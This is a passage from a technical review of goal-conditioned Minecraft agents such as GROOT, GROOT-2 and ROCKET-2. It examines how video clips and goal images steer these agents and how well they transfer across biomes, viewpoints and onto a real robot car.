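VPT also gives a rough idea of what an agent can do with the scene alone, since it has no goal input. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares VPT and GROOT on 12 Minecraft tasks. In one task, VPT never succeeded and GROOT always did. In another, VPT succeeded in 73% of runs and GROOT in 76%, so the scene alone could largely explain GROOT's success there. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clip, because GROOT and VPT learned from different recordings. A better test would be to run GROOT on the same task with the wrong clip.

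Lifshitz and colleagues came closer to such a wrong-goal control with STEVE-1. They gave it 11 visual goals and used MineCLIP to measure how close each run came to each goal. The matching goal produced the closest result in all but two cases, in which STEVE-1 confused digging with getting dirt and swimming with going underwater. This is good evidence that the clip determines what STEVE-1 does, although both the goals and the scores came from MineCLIP. Lifshitz and colleagues took the clips from ordinary gameplay recordings and did not try to choose ones from a different biome.

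The content of the clip affects how much GROOT chops, beyond the effect of having trees nearby. In one test, Cai and colleagues joined a clip of tree-chopping to a clip of hunting, shortened the result to the usual length, and put GROOT in a forest and in a plain with animals. With the mixed clip, GROOT did both activities, but only about 60% as much of each as it did with a clip of that activity alone.

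Habits were still interfering. In some tasks, such as making obsidian, GROOT kept wandering off. Cai and colleagues borrowed STEVE-1's formula, but in place of a run without a goal they subtracted the scores that GROOT produced with a clip of a player travelling freely:

scores = (1 + λ) × scores with the task clip − λ × scores with the wandering clip

Suppose attacking and walking forward both score 2 with the task clip, but score 1 and 3 respectively with the wandering clip. If λ is 1.5, attacking's combined score is 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 3.5, and walking's is 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 3 = 0.5. The two actions were equally likely with the task clip alone, but attacking is now about 20 times as likely as walking, because the probabilities depend on the exponentials of the scores.

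This helped with obsidian, snow golems, covering the hole and enchanting a sword. GROOT had evidently extracted some information about these tasks from the clip, but not enough to overcome its tendency to explore. It needed a λ of about 1.5, compared with roughly 6.5 for STEVE-1. Cai and colleagues suggest that STEVE-1 needs a higher λ because VPT learned its behaviour without goals.

### Clues from changes to the encoder

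If the KL penalty removes details specific to one recording, it should matter most when the agent has to apply a skill in new surroundings. Cai and colleagues trained a version of GROOT without the penalty and compared the two on three tasks, with ten runs each. The version with the penalty collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood. The two versions did not differ significantly with the bow. Their explanation is that an agent has to find trees or dive to the right spot in varied terrain, but can shoot an arrow anywhere.

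The pattern fits, but it is based on three tasks and few runs. It also doesn't show that the penalty makes the agent less sensitive to the biome in the clip. The penalty largely doesn't affect scenery visible at the start of a clip, so the gain could come from discarding other information, such as the player's exact route.

A second comparison gave the encoder more room, with three condition slots instead of one. The team measured average results on six tasks.

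| Task | One slot | Three slots |
|---|---|---|
| Running (distance) | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Building a pillar (height) | 37.6 | 13.3 |
| Collecting grass | 23.8 | 5.6 |
| Collecting seagrass | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Collecting dirt | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Mining stone | 12.2 | 11.2 |

With three slots instead of one, the policy could attend to different parts of the clip's content at different stages. Yet performance dropped in every task except running, and by well over half in three of them. Cai and colleagues speculate that a larger embedding generalises less well. That would make sense, since it can store more details of a particular recording, and those details always help in self-imitation training. Another possibility is that the larger version was harder to train.

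The team also plotted the embeddings of clips from seven activities, such as chopping trees, hunting and mining. The activities were mixed together before training and formed clusters afterwards, slightly clearer ones with the KL penalty. The surroundings alone could separate many of these clips, since players mine ores underground, trade in villages and craft in menus, so the clusters don't show that the encoder learned to ignore the surroundings. Some clips of chopping and harvesting overlapped, probably because both involve pressing attack repeatedly. The embedding may therefore partly reflect which buttons the player pressed, as well as the player's goal.

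### Choosing the right clip

GROOT's performance depends a good deal on which clip it gets, even among clips that a person would say show the same thing. Cai and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they think an encoder trained without labels won't necessarily represent a clip the way people interpret it.

Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, investigated whether failures come from the clip or from the agent's ability to play. They encoded a clip as a goal embedding of 512 numbers, let GROOT attempt the task a few hundred times, and picked out the best and worst attempts. Then, without changing the policy, they adjusted the embedding to make the actions in the best attempts more likely and those in the worst less likely.

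Tuning the embedding improved GROOT's results by an average of 72% across 17 tasks. Its success rate at collecting dirt rose from 27% to 63%. Zhao and colleagues also tuned embeddings from five different clips of wood collection, and all five eventually outperformed the best clip that people had selected. GROOT never succeeded at throwing a trident with ordinary clips, but it did a few times after the team tuned the embedding on 20 human recordings.

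The policy could evidently do more than the clips led it to do. If GROOT fails with a clip from another biome, it may still be able to play in its current biome, and the failure may come from converting the clip to an embedding. The adjusted embeddings are not evidence of transfer from a demonstration, though, because they depend on hundreds of attempts at the task. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, still describes agents of this type as highly sensitive to the choice of instruction.

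Part of the trouble may come from cutting the training recordings every 128 frames. A segment can then contain the end of a tree-chopping sequence and the beginning of a hunt, so the encoder has to compress two goals into one embedding. To find better places to cut, Deng and colleagues had VPT predict the player's next action throughout a recording. They then cut the recording wherever VPT's error jumped, on the theory that players become harder to predict when they switch to something new. They also used the game's record of events such as crafting an item, which often don't cause a jump in VPT's error.

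GROOT improved by an average of 64% across the 12 tasks after Deng and colleagues retrained it on these segments, though its success rate on one task fell from 97% to 88%. So some of GROOT's weakness came from training clips that didn't show one clear goal, rather than from differences between biomes.

### What the change of biome cost

SkillForge always used a clip from another biome, and Cai and colleagues report no matching runs with clips from the same biome. GROOT's rating of 1829 therefore includes any performance lost to the change of biome, but there is no same-biome rating to compare it with. The comparison with STEVE-1 shows which agent did better under these conditions, but it can't isolate the effect of the change, since STEVE-1's clips came from the same recordings. Either agent might have done much better, or no better, with a clip from the biome it was playing in.

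The change of biome probably mattered little in many of the tasks. Twenty-three of the 30 tasks start in plains, and all five crafting tasks take place largely in menus that look the same everywhere. A bow works the same way in any biome, and a sheep looks much the same. The wood task is a better test because the agent has to find and recognise trees. The agent starts in a forest and follows a clip recorded elsewhere, which is roughly the reverse of following a forest clip in a savanna. An overall rating gives this task no more weight than the task of sleeping in a bed.

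Cai and colleagues also used only one clip per task. Even if they had added one from the same biome, any difference in results might have come from the player's technique or from how soon the tree appeared. GROOT is so sensitive to the choice of clip that a fair comparison would need several clips from each biome. The team also picked the best of six recordings, so the results probably overstate how well GROOT would do with an arbitrary clip.

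The team also did not keep any biome out of the training data. GROOT learned from all the contractor recordings, which came from ordinary Minecraft worlds with many biomes. It had almost certainly seen plains and forests both in reference videos and as places to play. SkillForge therefore tests an unfamiliar pairing of biomes, and gives little evidence about how the agent would handle a new biome.

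Zhao and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison. They tested GROOT, before any adjustment, on 17 tasks in their original settings and again after changing one or more features, such as the seed, the biome, the tool or the position of an object. After the changes, GROOT did worse in eight tasks, better in seven and the same in two. Its success rate at carving pumpkins fell from 48% to 17% when the task moved from plains to forest. Its success rate at fighting spiders rose from 32% to 83%.

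Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing the two settings directly, because the changes could make a task easier or harder. These figures therefore don't measure the effect of a new biome alone. A forest, for instance, leaves less open ground for placing a pumpkin. In *MCU*, a larger set of Minecraft tests, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) also found that agents did worse when the same task had harder starting conditions, such as a weaker sword for hunting a sheep.

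To show whether a mismatch between the clip's biome and the one GROOT plays in hurts its performance, a test has to combine clips from each of several biomes with play in each of them. If GROOT carves fewer pumpkins in the forest whichever clip it gets, the forest is the problem. If it does well there with a forest clip but badly with one from the plains, the mismatch is the problem.

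## GROOT-2: copying the movements instead of the goal

Self-imitation training doesn't require GROOT to separate a player's goal from the movements that happened to achieve it. In *GROOT-2*, Cai and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way needs outside information about what people mean by a clip, which they supply as text labels on part of the training data. In a simulated robot task, the labels raised the agent's success rate at following videos from 10% to 76%. GROOT-2 also did better than GROOT in Minecraft, but by a smaller margin, and it is less clear how much of that gain came from the labels.

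### Many embeddings with the same loss

GROOT's training objective is the sum of a behaviour cloning loss (BC) and a penalty (KL) on the information in the goal embedding. Storing more about the recording in the embedding lowers BC but raises KL, so very different embeddings can have about the same total. Cai and colleagues call this latent space ambiguity.

Suppose a mine tunnel forks. Half the players go left and half go right, and nothing on the screen beforehand shows which way a player will go. If BC and KL have equal weight and the networks are flexible enough, the average losses at the fork are as follows.

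| What the embedding reveals about the turn | BC | KL | Total | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| A hint that is right nine times in ten | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.47 |
| The exact turn | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The last column is the ratio that Cai and colleagues use to tell these cases apart:

R = BC / (BC + KL)

When R is near 0, the embedding determines nearly every action and the screen has little effect, which is mechanical imitation. When R is near 1, the policy acts on the screen alone, which is posterior collapse. Cai and colleagues place other embeddings between these extremes. Those with lower R record a rough path, while those with higher R, which a useful agent needs, record the purpose of the behaviour, such as interacting with a particular object.

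The underlying theory comes from *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017), which showed that, with sufficiently flexible networks, a model that ignores its embedding can score as well on the standard loss as one that stores everything in it. In a small example, the data came from a hidden choice between two options, with enough noise added that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the choice. (A coin flip carries 0.69 nats.) A model trained with the standard loss reproduced the data almost perfectly, but its embedding held only 0.0002 nats. When the team trained the same model to store 0.5 nats, it recovered the two options. The results were essentially the same from dozens of random starting points.

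The tie in the table depends on BC and KL having equal weight. GROOT-2's loss, as Cai and colleagues write it, multiplies KL by only 0.1. Storing the exact turn then gives a total loss of 0.069, while storing nothing still gives 0.693, so training favours the embedding that dictates the action. Alemi and colleagues describe the same tendency for any weight well below 1. Of the two extremes, mechanical imitation is therefore the more likely problem in practice when the weight is small.

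A large weight has the opposite effect. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, examined ACT, a widely used method for training robot arms from demonstrations. ACT's encoder compresses the demonstrated actions into an embedding, but the penalty has a weight of 10, so each nat of the penalty adds 10 to the loss, while the rest of the loss is about 0.09. On ACT's own tasks, the embedding barely helped to reconstruct the actions at any nonzero weight Kang tried. Kang also replaced the encoder's output with random noise during training. The robot still passed a cube from one gripper to the other in 74.0% of runs, compared with 74.4% with the normal encoder.

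This is acceptable for ACT, because it sets the embedding to zero after training and relies only on the cameras and joint positions. Posterior collapse is far more serious for a reference-conditioned agent, because the goal can reach the policy only through the embedding.

### The diamond and the lava

In Cai and colleagues' example of the diamond-mining clip, the agent trains by reproducing the player's actions in the cave where the clip was recorded. Because the diamond is straight ahead, an embedding that means "walk forward, then hold attack" and one that means "mine the diamond" both predict those actions.

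The agent is then placed in a different cave and given the same clip, but now there is lava in front of it and the diamonds are somewhere else. If the embedding holds the path, the policy has learned to rely more on the embedding than on the screen to predict the next action. The two never conflicted in training, so the agent follows the embedding and walks into the lava. If the embedding holds only the goal, the policy has always had to find the route from the screen, so the agent can go around the lava and reach the diamonds.

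An agent with posterior collapse would probably also survive, because the players in its recordings avoided lava. It might even mine a diamond if it came across one. Staying out of the lava therefore rules out copying the movements but doesn't show that the agent took its goal from the clip.

R can't show whether the embedding encodes the goal or the movements either. It measures how much information the embedding contributes, and "left" may contain as much information as "towards the diamond". Cai and colleagues say that embeddings become more high-level as R increases, but they present this as an intuition. The cave example is also an illustration, and they don't report how many agents fell in.

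### Pulling videos towards text

GROOT-2 learns from two kinds of recordings at once. Most have no labels, and for these the loss is close to GROOT's:

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g) + β₁ KL(e(g | o₁, …, o_N) ‖ e(g | o₁))

where e is the encoder, N is the length of the clip and β₁ is 0.1. GROOT-2 has no separate prior network, because the same encoder predicts the embedding from the first frame. Cai and colleagues call this constrained self-imitation.

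The remaining recordings come with a text w, such as a description of mining a certain block. The encoder turns the text into a distribution over embeddings, and GROOT-2 draws an embedding g_w from it. The loss for these recordings is

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g_w) − β₂ log e(g_w | o₁, …, o_N)

The sum trains the policy to reproduce the player's actions from the text's embedding. The same text may belong to hundreds of recordings in which players took different routes, so its embedding can't contain the route, and the policy has to get the route from the screen.

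The rest of the formula, with β₂ also 0.1, aligns the videos with the texts. It rewards the encoder for giving the text's embedding a high probability from the video alone. Suppose one number in the text's embedding is 2, and the video's distribution for that number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The negative log probability is then 2.92. If training moves the mean to 1, the negative log probability falls to 1.42, which lowers the loss by 0.15 after multiplying by β₂. The alignment term moves only the video's embedding, because Cai and colleagues block it from changing the text's.

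Suppose one recording shows a player hunting sheep by running left across a plain, and another shows a player hunting sheep by running right through a forest. If both have the same label, alignment pulls their embeddings to the same place, so the embeddings can hold little information about the direction or the trees. This helps an agent whose clips come from a different world, because GROOT's KL penalty does almost nothing to remove information about a biome that is visible from the first frame. But alignment removes this information only for labels that occur in several biomes. If all the recordings with a certain label come from deserts, the embedding can still encode the desert.

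Cai and colleagues generated the Minecraft labels automatically from the contractor recordings, which include a log of events such as picking up an item, breaking a block or killing an animal. They used ChatGPT to turn each type of event into a description. For each event in the log, they cut a 128-frame segment, with 112 frames from before the event and 16 from after, and skipped any segment that overlapped with an earlier one. With at most 2,000 segments for each of 1,518 types of event, this produced 414,387 labelled segments, so about 35% of the data had labels. Ordinary web video has no such log, and it also lacks the record of the player's actions that GROOT-2 needs.

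### Pushing blocks on a table

The clearest evidence comes from Language Table, a Google simulator in which a robot arm pushes eight plastic blocks of various colours and shapes around a board. An instruction might be to put the red moon next to the blue moon. Cai and colleagues trained agents on 100 million scripted demonstrations, half of them with the text removed. To test whether the agents could follow videos, they selected five clips with a fairly clear purpose for each of five kinds of task. The agent had 200 steps to finish. The table gives success rates for GROOT and for GROOT-2 with half of the labels.

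| Task | GROOT, video | GROOT-2, video | GROOT-2, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to another block | 8% | 78% | 84% |
| Push a block to a place on the board | 10% | 68% | 70% |
| Push a block to a given side of another | 4% | 64% | 74% |
| Push a block in a given direction | 8% | 78% | 82% |
| Separate blocks | 12% | 96% | 98% |
| Overall | 8% | 76% | 82% |

GROOT roughly copied the arm's path in the clip, regardless of which block it was pushing. This works only if the right block is in the same place as in the clip.

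GROOT-2 also has a different network design from GROOT, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the labels made the difference. Cai and colleagues therefore trained GROOT-2 on the same amount of data without the labelling loss. Its success rate with videos fell from 76% to 10%, and like GROOT, it copied the arm's movements while ignoring colours and shapes. It did about as badly as GROOT, so nearly all of the improvement in this task came from the labels.

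In another experiment, Cai and colleagues varied the share of recordings with labels and measured how well GROOT-2 followed text. With no labels, the agent had never learned what any sentence meant, but it still succeeded 10% of the time. GROOT succeeded 8% of the time with a video, so copying the arm's path seems to have helped about as much as having no usable instruction.

Success with text instructions then rose to 65% when a quarter of the recordings had labels and to 82% when half did. Labelling 80% of the recordings added only one more percentage point. Cai and colleagues suggest labelling about half, although this experiment tested text instructions and the best share for videos might differ.

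Constrained self-imitation is still necessary even with the labels. When the team removed the loss for unlabelled recordings, success with text fell from 82% to 12%. They explain that, without the limit on the embedding, the video encoder tends to infer the player's actions, much as VPT's inverse dynamics model does, and store them. Meanwhile, the text embeddings collapse and stop affecting the policy. The same model can therefore fail at either end of the R scale, depending on whether the instruction is video or text.

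### A hundred Minecraft tasks

For Minecraft, Cai and colleagues expanded SkillForge from 30 tasks to 100, in eight groups, and ran each task 30 times. VPT, which takes no goal, is again the baseline for what an agent can achieve from the scene and its habits.

| Group (number of tasks) | VPT | GROOT, video | GROOT-2, video | GROOT-2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat (16) | 11% | 18% | 37% | 40% |
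| Hunt (10) | 20% | 28% | 48% | 43% |
| Ride (4) | 7% | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Breed (8) | 2% | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| Craft (20) | 4% | 15% | 27% | 18% |
| Mine (20) | 7% | 22% | 36% | 37% |
| Interact (10) | 21% | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| Plant (12) | 22% | 75% | 77% | 75% |

If every task counts equally, GROOT's average success rate is about 30% and GROOT-2's with videos is about 42%. In hunting, GROOT kept pressing attack, as the player in the clip had done, and succeeded only 8 percentage points more often than VPT. GROOT-2 followed the animals around and succeeded 28 points more often than VPT. Animals move differently in every run, so copying the player's recorded movements is of little use. In planting, where GROOT already succeeded 75% of the time, GROOT-2 did hardly any better.

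Cai and colleagues attribute the better hunting to the text labels. The Language Table results make that plausible, but they report no Minecraft version of GROOT-2 without the labelling loss, so other changes could have contributed. GROOT-2 starts from image and text networks already trained to match pictures with words, and its policy uses the goal embedding to focus on particular parts of each screen image. This could help an agent keep track of a pig even without labels. On Language Table, starting the image network from scratch lowered success from 82% to 76%, a small drop compared with the effect of removing the labels.

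The team also tested how much the unlabelled recordings contribute. They trained versions of GROOT-2 with none, a quarter, half or all of them and scored each version relative to skilled players on five tasks, with 20 runs each. An agent that collected 15 logs when a skilled player collected 20 would score 0.75. Scores rose with the amount of unlabelled recordings, and the score for climbing a mountain was five times as high with all of them as with none.

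No text in the training data described climbing mountains or opening chests, so GROOT-2 must have learned to follow clips of at least some activities that the labels never name. That makes the method more useful, because an agent limited to labelled activities could take its instructions in text instead. The evidence that GROOT-2 was following the clip, rather than acting out of habit, would be stronger if the team had also placed it at the foot of a mountain and shown it a clip of something else.

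### What the labels decide

On Language Table, GROOT-2 did about 6 points worse with videos than with text. Cai and colleagues suspect this is because the clips are ambiguous. If the arm pushes a green star up against a red moon, the clip could mean "put the star next to the moon" or "move the star to the right". The gap was largest, at 10 points, when the block had to end up on a particular side of another block. A clip of this looks much like a clip of a task where any side would do. The gap was smallest, at 2 points, for separating blocks and for pushing a block to a place on the board. Except for separating blocks, the figures are uncertain by 5 to 9 points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

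Labeling all the recordings with text didn't close the gap. Overall success was 78% with video instructions and 84% with text instructions. Alignment can teach the encoder what people usually mean by a certain kind of clip, but it can't recover information missing from the clip.

In Minecraft, videos did better than text in crafting, by 27% to 18%, and in interacting with objects. A clip of crafting also shows which menu to open and where to put each item, and this detail may make up for the clip being less clear than text.

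The labels also determine what the agent learns to imitate from a clip. Cai and colleagues labelled 30% of the recordings from four Atari games with players' scores instead of text, so that the agent would match the skill shown in the clip. Without the labels, the embeddings separated only large differences in score, and in Hero they barely did that. With the labels, the embeddings reflected gradual differences in all four games, and the agents matched the level of play in the clips more closely. If the labels had described routes, the same recording of Hero could have been used to teach an agent a route.

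Minecraft's log records the type of block a player breaks, so in the running example the labels would tend to tie the forest clip to oak logs in particular. The alignment loss doesn't directly encourage GROOT-2 to count an acacia as a success. GROOT-2 might still chop one, because its text network presumably represents "oak log" and "acacia log" similarly, but the label "wood" alone would work better for this.

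### Changing the reference's world

No GROOT-2 experiment changed the world where a clip was recorded while keeping the task and the play world the same. On Language Table, every clip showed the same kind of board the agent worked on. In Minecraft, the results don't separate clips recorded in similar surroundings from those recorded in different ones. In Atari, the embeddings of clips from different games formed a common pattern ordered by score, and Cai and colleagues think this helps knowledge carry over between games. But they report no runs in which a clip from one game set the goal in another. The experiments show that labels greatly reduce copying of movements, but not how much performance an agent with labels still loses when the biome changes.

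A later Minecraft experiment did vary the reference's world, but its references were images instead of videos. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) tested ROCKET-2, an agent whose goal is a picture with the target object marked. They trained it further on their recordings, then asked it to reach and interact with the same targets using three kinds of goal image.

| Agent | Same world, close to the target | Same world, far from the target | Different world |
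|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-2 | 75% | 24% | 30% |
| Attacca | 89% | 89% | 81% |

ROCKET-2 did no better with a picture taken from a distance in its own world than with one from another world, so the change of world can't be the whole explanation. In one run with a distant picture, it found and approached the diamond ore, then backed away until its screen looked like the picture. Seo and Yoon conclude that it was reproducing the view in the goal image, and doing so completes the task only if the picture was taken within reach of the target. This resembles mechanical imitation, except that the agent copies a viewpoint instead of a series of movements.

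Seo and Yoon's own agent, Attacca, starts from ROCKET-2's trained network. They trained it by pairing each recording with a picture of the same type of target from a different world, so reproducing the picture never led to the target. This removes the pairing shift directly, whereas GROOT-2's labels only push the encoder towards discarding the surroundings. It also requires labels that identify which recordings share a type of target. Seo and Yoon also trained Attacca to mark the target on its own screen and to recognise whether it was searching, approaching or interacting, so the new pairing may not account for all of the improvement.

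Seo and Yoon also tested the original GROOT with videos, after training it further on the same recordings. It succeeded in 1% of mining runs, 4% of hunting runs and no placing runs. These tasks are harder than most in SkillForge because the target starts out of view among other objects, and a single wrong block or animal counts as failure. There were no matching runs in which GROOT got a clip from its own world, so its low scores can't be attributed to the change of world. Seo and Yoon did not test GROOT-2.

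## ROCKET-2 and its successor: goal images from another viewpoint

A player who wants an agent to kill one particular sheep can take a screenshot and outline the sheep. Unlike a clip, the outlined picture shows exactly which object matters. However, the player may see the sheep clearly while a house blocks the agent's view. This is a viewpoint shift, in which the reference shows the agent's own world from a different camera position.

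Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *ROCKET-2*, trained a Minecraft agent for this situation. Its predecessor, ROCKET-1, needed an outline of the target on its own current screen. A separate program, SAM-2, had to redraw the outline as the camera moved, which was slow, and nobody could outline a target that was out of sight. ROCKET-2 can work from a single outlined picture and a type of interaction, such as breaking or using. Its policy is

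π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, o_g, m_g, c)

where o_g is the goal image, m_g is the mask that marks which pixels belong to the target, and c is the interaction type. The network doesn't compress the picture into a single goal embedding, as GROOT does with a clip. It divides the goal image and the current screen into 196 patches each and compares them directly, then combines the results over the last 128 steps.

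### Training pairs from a single clip

The training data come from OpenAI's contractor recordings for VPT, which contain no outlines. Cai and colleagues' software finds a moment when the player interacts with an object, and SAM-2 outlines the object as it appears just before the interaction. SAM-2 then tracks the object backwards through the recording until it reaches an earlier interaction or a length limit. Every frame of the resulting clip has an outline of that object, which is empty if the object is out of view.

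Any frame that shows the target can serve as the goal image for the whole clip. In a clip of a player walking up to an oak and chopping it, the oak is small and near the left edge in the first frame, and fills the screen in the last. If the last frame is the goal image, the network has to match the oak in it to the small one in the first frame.

This method needs no human labelling, but the goal image always comes from the same world as the gameplay, and usually from nearby. Cai and colleagues blame some of ROCKET-2's failures on the short clips and the limited variety of views. Some outlines are also wrong. Seo and Yoon show examples in which the outline marks the tool in the player's hand instead of the ore, or is empty even though ore fills the screen.

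### The two auxiliary losses

Cai and colleagues found that behaviour cloning alone taught the network too little about how two views of the same place fit together. A player walking forward will probably continue, so the network can often predict the next action without locating the target. The researchers therefore trained it to predict two more things at every step.

The cross-view consistency loss trains the network to locate the target on the agent's own screen, given the outline in the goal image. To save computation, the network predicts only the centroid, which is the average position of the target's pixels:

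pₜ = Σ (i, j) mₜ(i, j) / Σ mₜ(i, j)

Here mₜ(i, j) is 1 if the pixel in row i and column j belongs to the target and 0 if it doesn't. If the target covers rows 10 and 11 of columns 20 and 21, the centroid is (10.5, 20.5). When two similar trees stand side by side, walking forward may be the right action whichever tree is the target, but the correct centroid depends on which one it is.

The target visibility loss trains the network to predict whether the target is on the screen at all. Without it, the network could settle for whatever looks most like the outlined object. The answer also affects what the agent should do next, since it can approach a visible target but has to look around for a hidden one. The full loss gives the three predictions equal weight:

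−Σₜ [log P(aₜ) + log P(pₜ) + log P(vₜ)]

where P is the probability that the network gives to the player's actual action, the correct centroid and the correct answer about visibility, vₜ.

Cai and colleagues added the losses one at a time and measured success on three tasks.

| Training loss | Go to a house in a village | Mine an emerald | Use the left chest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 52% | 78% | 65% | 65% |
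| With target visibility | 63% | 83% | 68% | 71% |
| With target visibility and cross-view consistency | 85% | 97% | 100% | 94% |

The chest task shows the problem most clearly. With two chests, an agent choosing at random should be right about half the time, and behaviour cloning alone did only somewhat better. Predicting visibility hardly helped, perhaps because the agent could already see both chests. There was no version with only the consistency loss, so it's unclear how much the visibility loss adds once the network has learned to locate the target.

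### How far apart the views were

The main test was 12 tasks that require the agent to interact with the correct object. In one, it has to kill the sheep in the right-hand pen, and killing the one in the left-hand pen counts as failure. GROOT and a text-following version of STEVE-1 succeeded less than 20% of the time on most tasks. In most cases, ROCKET-2 matched or beat ROCKET-1's best results while running three to six times as fast.

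This test involved little change in viewpoint, however. A model called Molmo marked the target on the agent's own screen, SAM-2 outlined it, and that frame became the goal image. In one set-up, the software replaced the goal image every 60 frames. ROCKET-2 was therefore mostly following an object it had recently seen from almost the same place.

The evidence for larger shifts consists of individual cases. In one, a person outlined a hay bale behind a house, while ROCKET-2 stood on the opposite side and could see only the house. It went round the house and found the bale, going left in some runs and right in others. In another, it picked the outlined tree over a similar one. Cai and colleagues also found from the network's attention weights that it matched landmarks between the two views, even when they looked quite different. But when the views differed greatly, ROCKET-2 sometimes stopped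 one step short of the target. On long walks, its estimate of the target's position drifted.

### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained ROCKET-2 further on much more varied pairs of views. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earn a reward more likely, on about 100,000 automatically generated Minecraft tasks.

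To make a task, the software picks a world seed and a location, places blocks or animals there, and moves the player to a random position nearby to take a screenshot. It chooses one of the visible objects as the target and uses the positions of the object and the camera to calculate where the object appears in the picture. SAM-2 then outlines the object. The agent starts somewhere else, about 60 blocks from the target in the hardest tasks. It receives a reward only if it completes the interaction, and it has no player's route to copy.

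Average success across the five skills rose from 7% to 28%, and success in archery rose from less than 1% to 28%. The team penalised the agent when its action probabilities moved too far from ROCKET-2's original ones. Without this penalty, performance collapsed later in training. Agents trained without imitation learning failed.

The team also compared the new agent with earlier ones on tasks where the target started out of sight and the agent had about 30 seconds. The new agent succeeded in 48% of runs, while most of the earlier agents succeeded only on easier groups of tasks, where they could see the target or any object of the right kind would do. Each experiment had 32 runs, so the 48% could be off by up to about 17 percentage points either way.

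STEVE-1's scores stayed near zero when the team gave it the same reinforcement learning with text instructions. Cai and colleagues conclude that language gives an agent little help in finding a hidden object, whereas a picture shows landmarks near it. That is plausible, but STEVE-1 also differs in its model and earlier training, so the type of instruction may not explain the whole difference.

### Trials in other 3D environments and on a real car

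The team then tried the agent outside Minecraft without training it further. They only translated its actions. On a small robot car, for example, the forward key meant driving ten centimetres. In DMLab, a 3D research environment, the agent had to collect fruit. In a realistic environment built with the Unreal game engine, it had to find an injured person and carry them to a stretcher. It did better than ROCKET-2 in both, but sometimes got stuck in dead ends in DMLab and couldn't open doors in the Unreal environment.

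The car had to find a yellow ball in a room. The team took the goal image by holding the car in the air so that its camera looked down on the scene. In the easy version, the car only had to turn right to see the ball, and both agents succeeded reliably. In the hard version, a cardboard box hid the ball and the car had to drive round it. ROCKET-2 succeeded in 3 of 12 trials and often turned on the spot. The new agent succeeded in 8 of 12, and in three trials it set off in the wrong direction but recovered. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

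The team also used goal images taken in different lighting with a phone, whose lens differs from that of the car's camera. They reported no loss of performance but gave no separate success count. The phone photos are a modest reference shift for an agent that had trained only on Minecraft screenshots.

Distance and unfamiliar surroundings caused more trouble. With a basketball more than ten metres straight ahead, the car failed in a bright hallway with a white marble floor, where it kept spinning round, but did better in a carpeted corridor. Cai and colleagues suspect that the white floor and walls looked too different from the training images. The car's camera was also much closer to the ground than a Minecraft player's eyes.

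### Goal images from a different world

In all these trials, the goal image showed the place where the new agent was acting. Going from Minecraft to a real room is a severe world shift, but the agent was still comparing two views of one place, as it had in training. The trials are evidence that it can also do this in new surroundings, but they don't test whether it can use a picture taken somewhere else.

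A picture from another world also changes what the goal means. If a player outlines an oak in the agent's own forest, the goal is that particular oak, and the rocks and trees around it help the agent find it. If the agent is in a savanna, that oak doesn't exist there, so the agent has to look for a similar tree and ignore the surroundings in the picture, which is nearly the opposite of what ROCKET-2 learned to do.

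Cai and colleagues show two attempts by the original ROCKET-2 to follow a goal image from a different world. In the first, the image showed a player building a dirt bridge in a savanna, while the agent was in a forest. The agent stacked blocks underneath itself and then started building sideways, but didn't manage a proper bridge. In the second, the image showed a house from the sky, and the agent found a similar house in its own world. These cases suggest that ROCKET-2 can get some meaning from a picture without shared landmarks. But Cai and colleagues report no success rates, and no runs from the same starting points with a different picture. The agent evidently had blocks to build with in the first case, so some of its building could be habit rather than a response to the image.

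Seo and Yoon measured how often agents succeeded when the goal image came from another world, using 200 runs for each kind of task. They tested ROCKET-2 as released and after further training on their own recordings, in which players search for a target before using it. They trained their own agent, Attacca, on the same recordings but with goal images from other worlds.

| Agent | Mining | Hunting | Placing blocks |
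|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-2, as released | 0.5% | 10% | 0% |
| ROCKET-2, after further training | 23.5% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| Attacca | 39% | 47.5% | 47% |

The change of world can't explain all of the failures of the released version of ROCKET-2, since the agent also had to search for the target. Further training improved it considerably, even though the goal images in that training still came from the same world the agent was playing in. Much of the original problem was therefore probably a lack of practice at searching.

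The further-trained ROCKET-2 often failed even after finding its target. In a longer test that included mining diamonds, it reached the diamond stage in 28 runs and had the ore in view at some point in 27 of them, but finished the stage in only 4. Attacca finished it in 39 of 42. This fits Seo and Yoon's explanation that ROCKET-2 tries to reproduce the view in the goal image. Attacca also did better with each of four goal images that had different backgrounds, succeeding in 68% to 96% of runs, compared with 8% to 28% for ROCKET-2.

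The drawback of Attacca's training is that its goal images identify only a type of target, so it never had to learn to tell which of two sheep a player meant. ROCKET-2's use of landmarks is an advantage when the player means the sheep in the right-hand pen. Seo and Yoon did not test ROCKET-2's reinforcement-learning successor. Its training rewarded finding targets by their surroundings, so it could depend on those surroundings even more than ROCKET-2 does.

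### Pantograph's Pan

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes a goal image without an outline. Alex, one of the robotics company's founders, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company trained Pan on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video. That is about seven times as much as VPT used.

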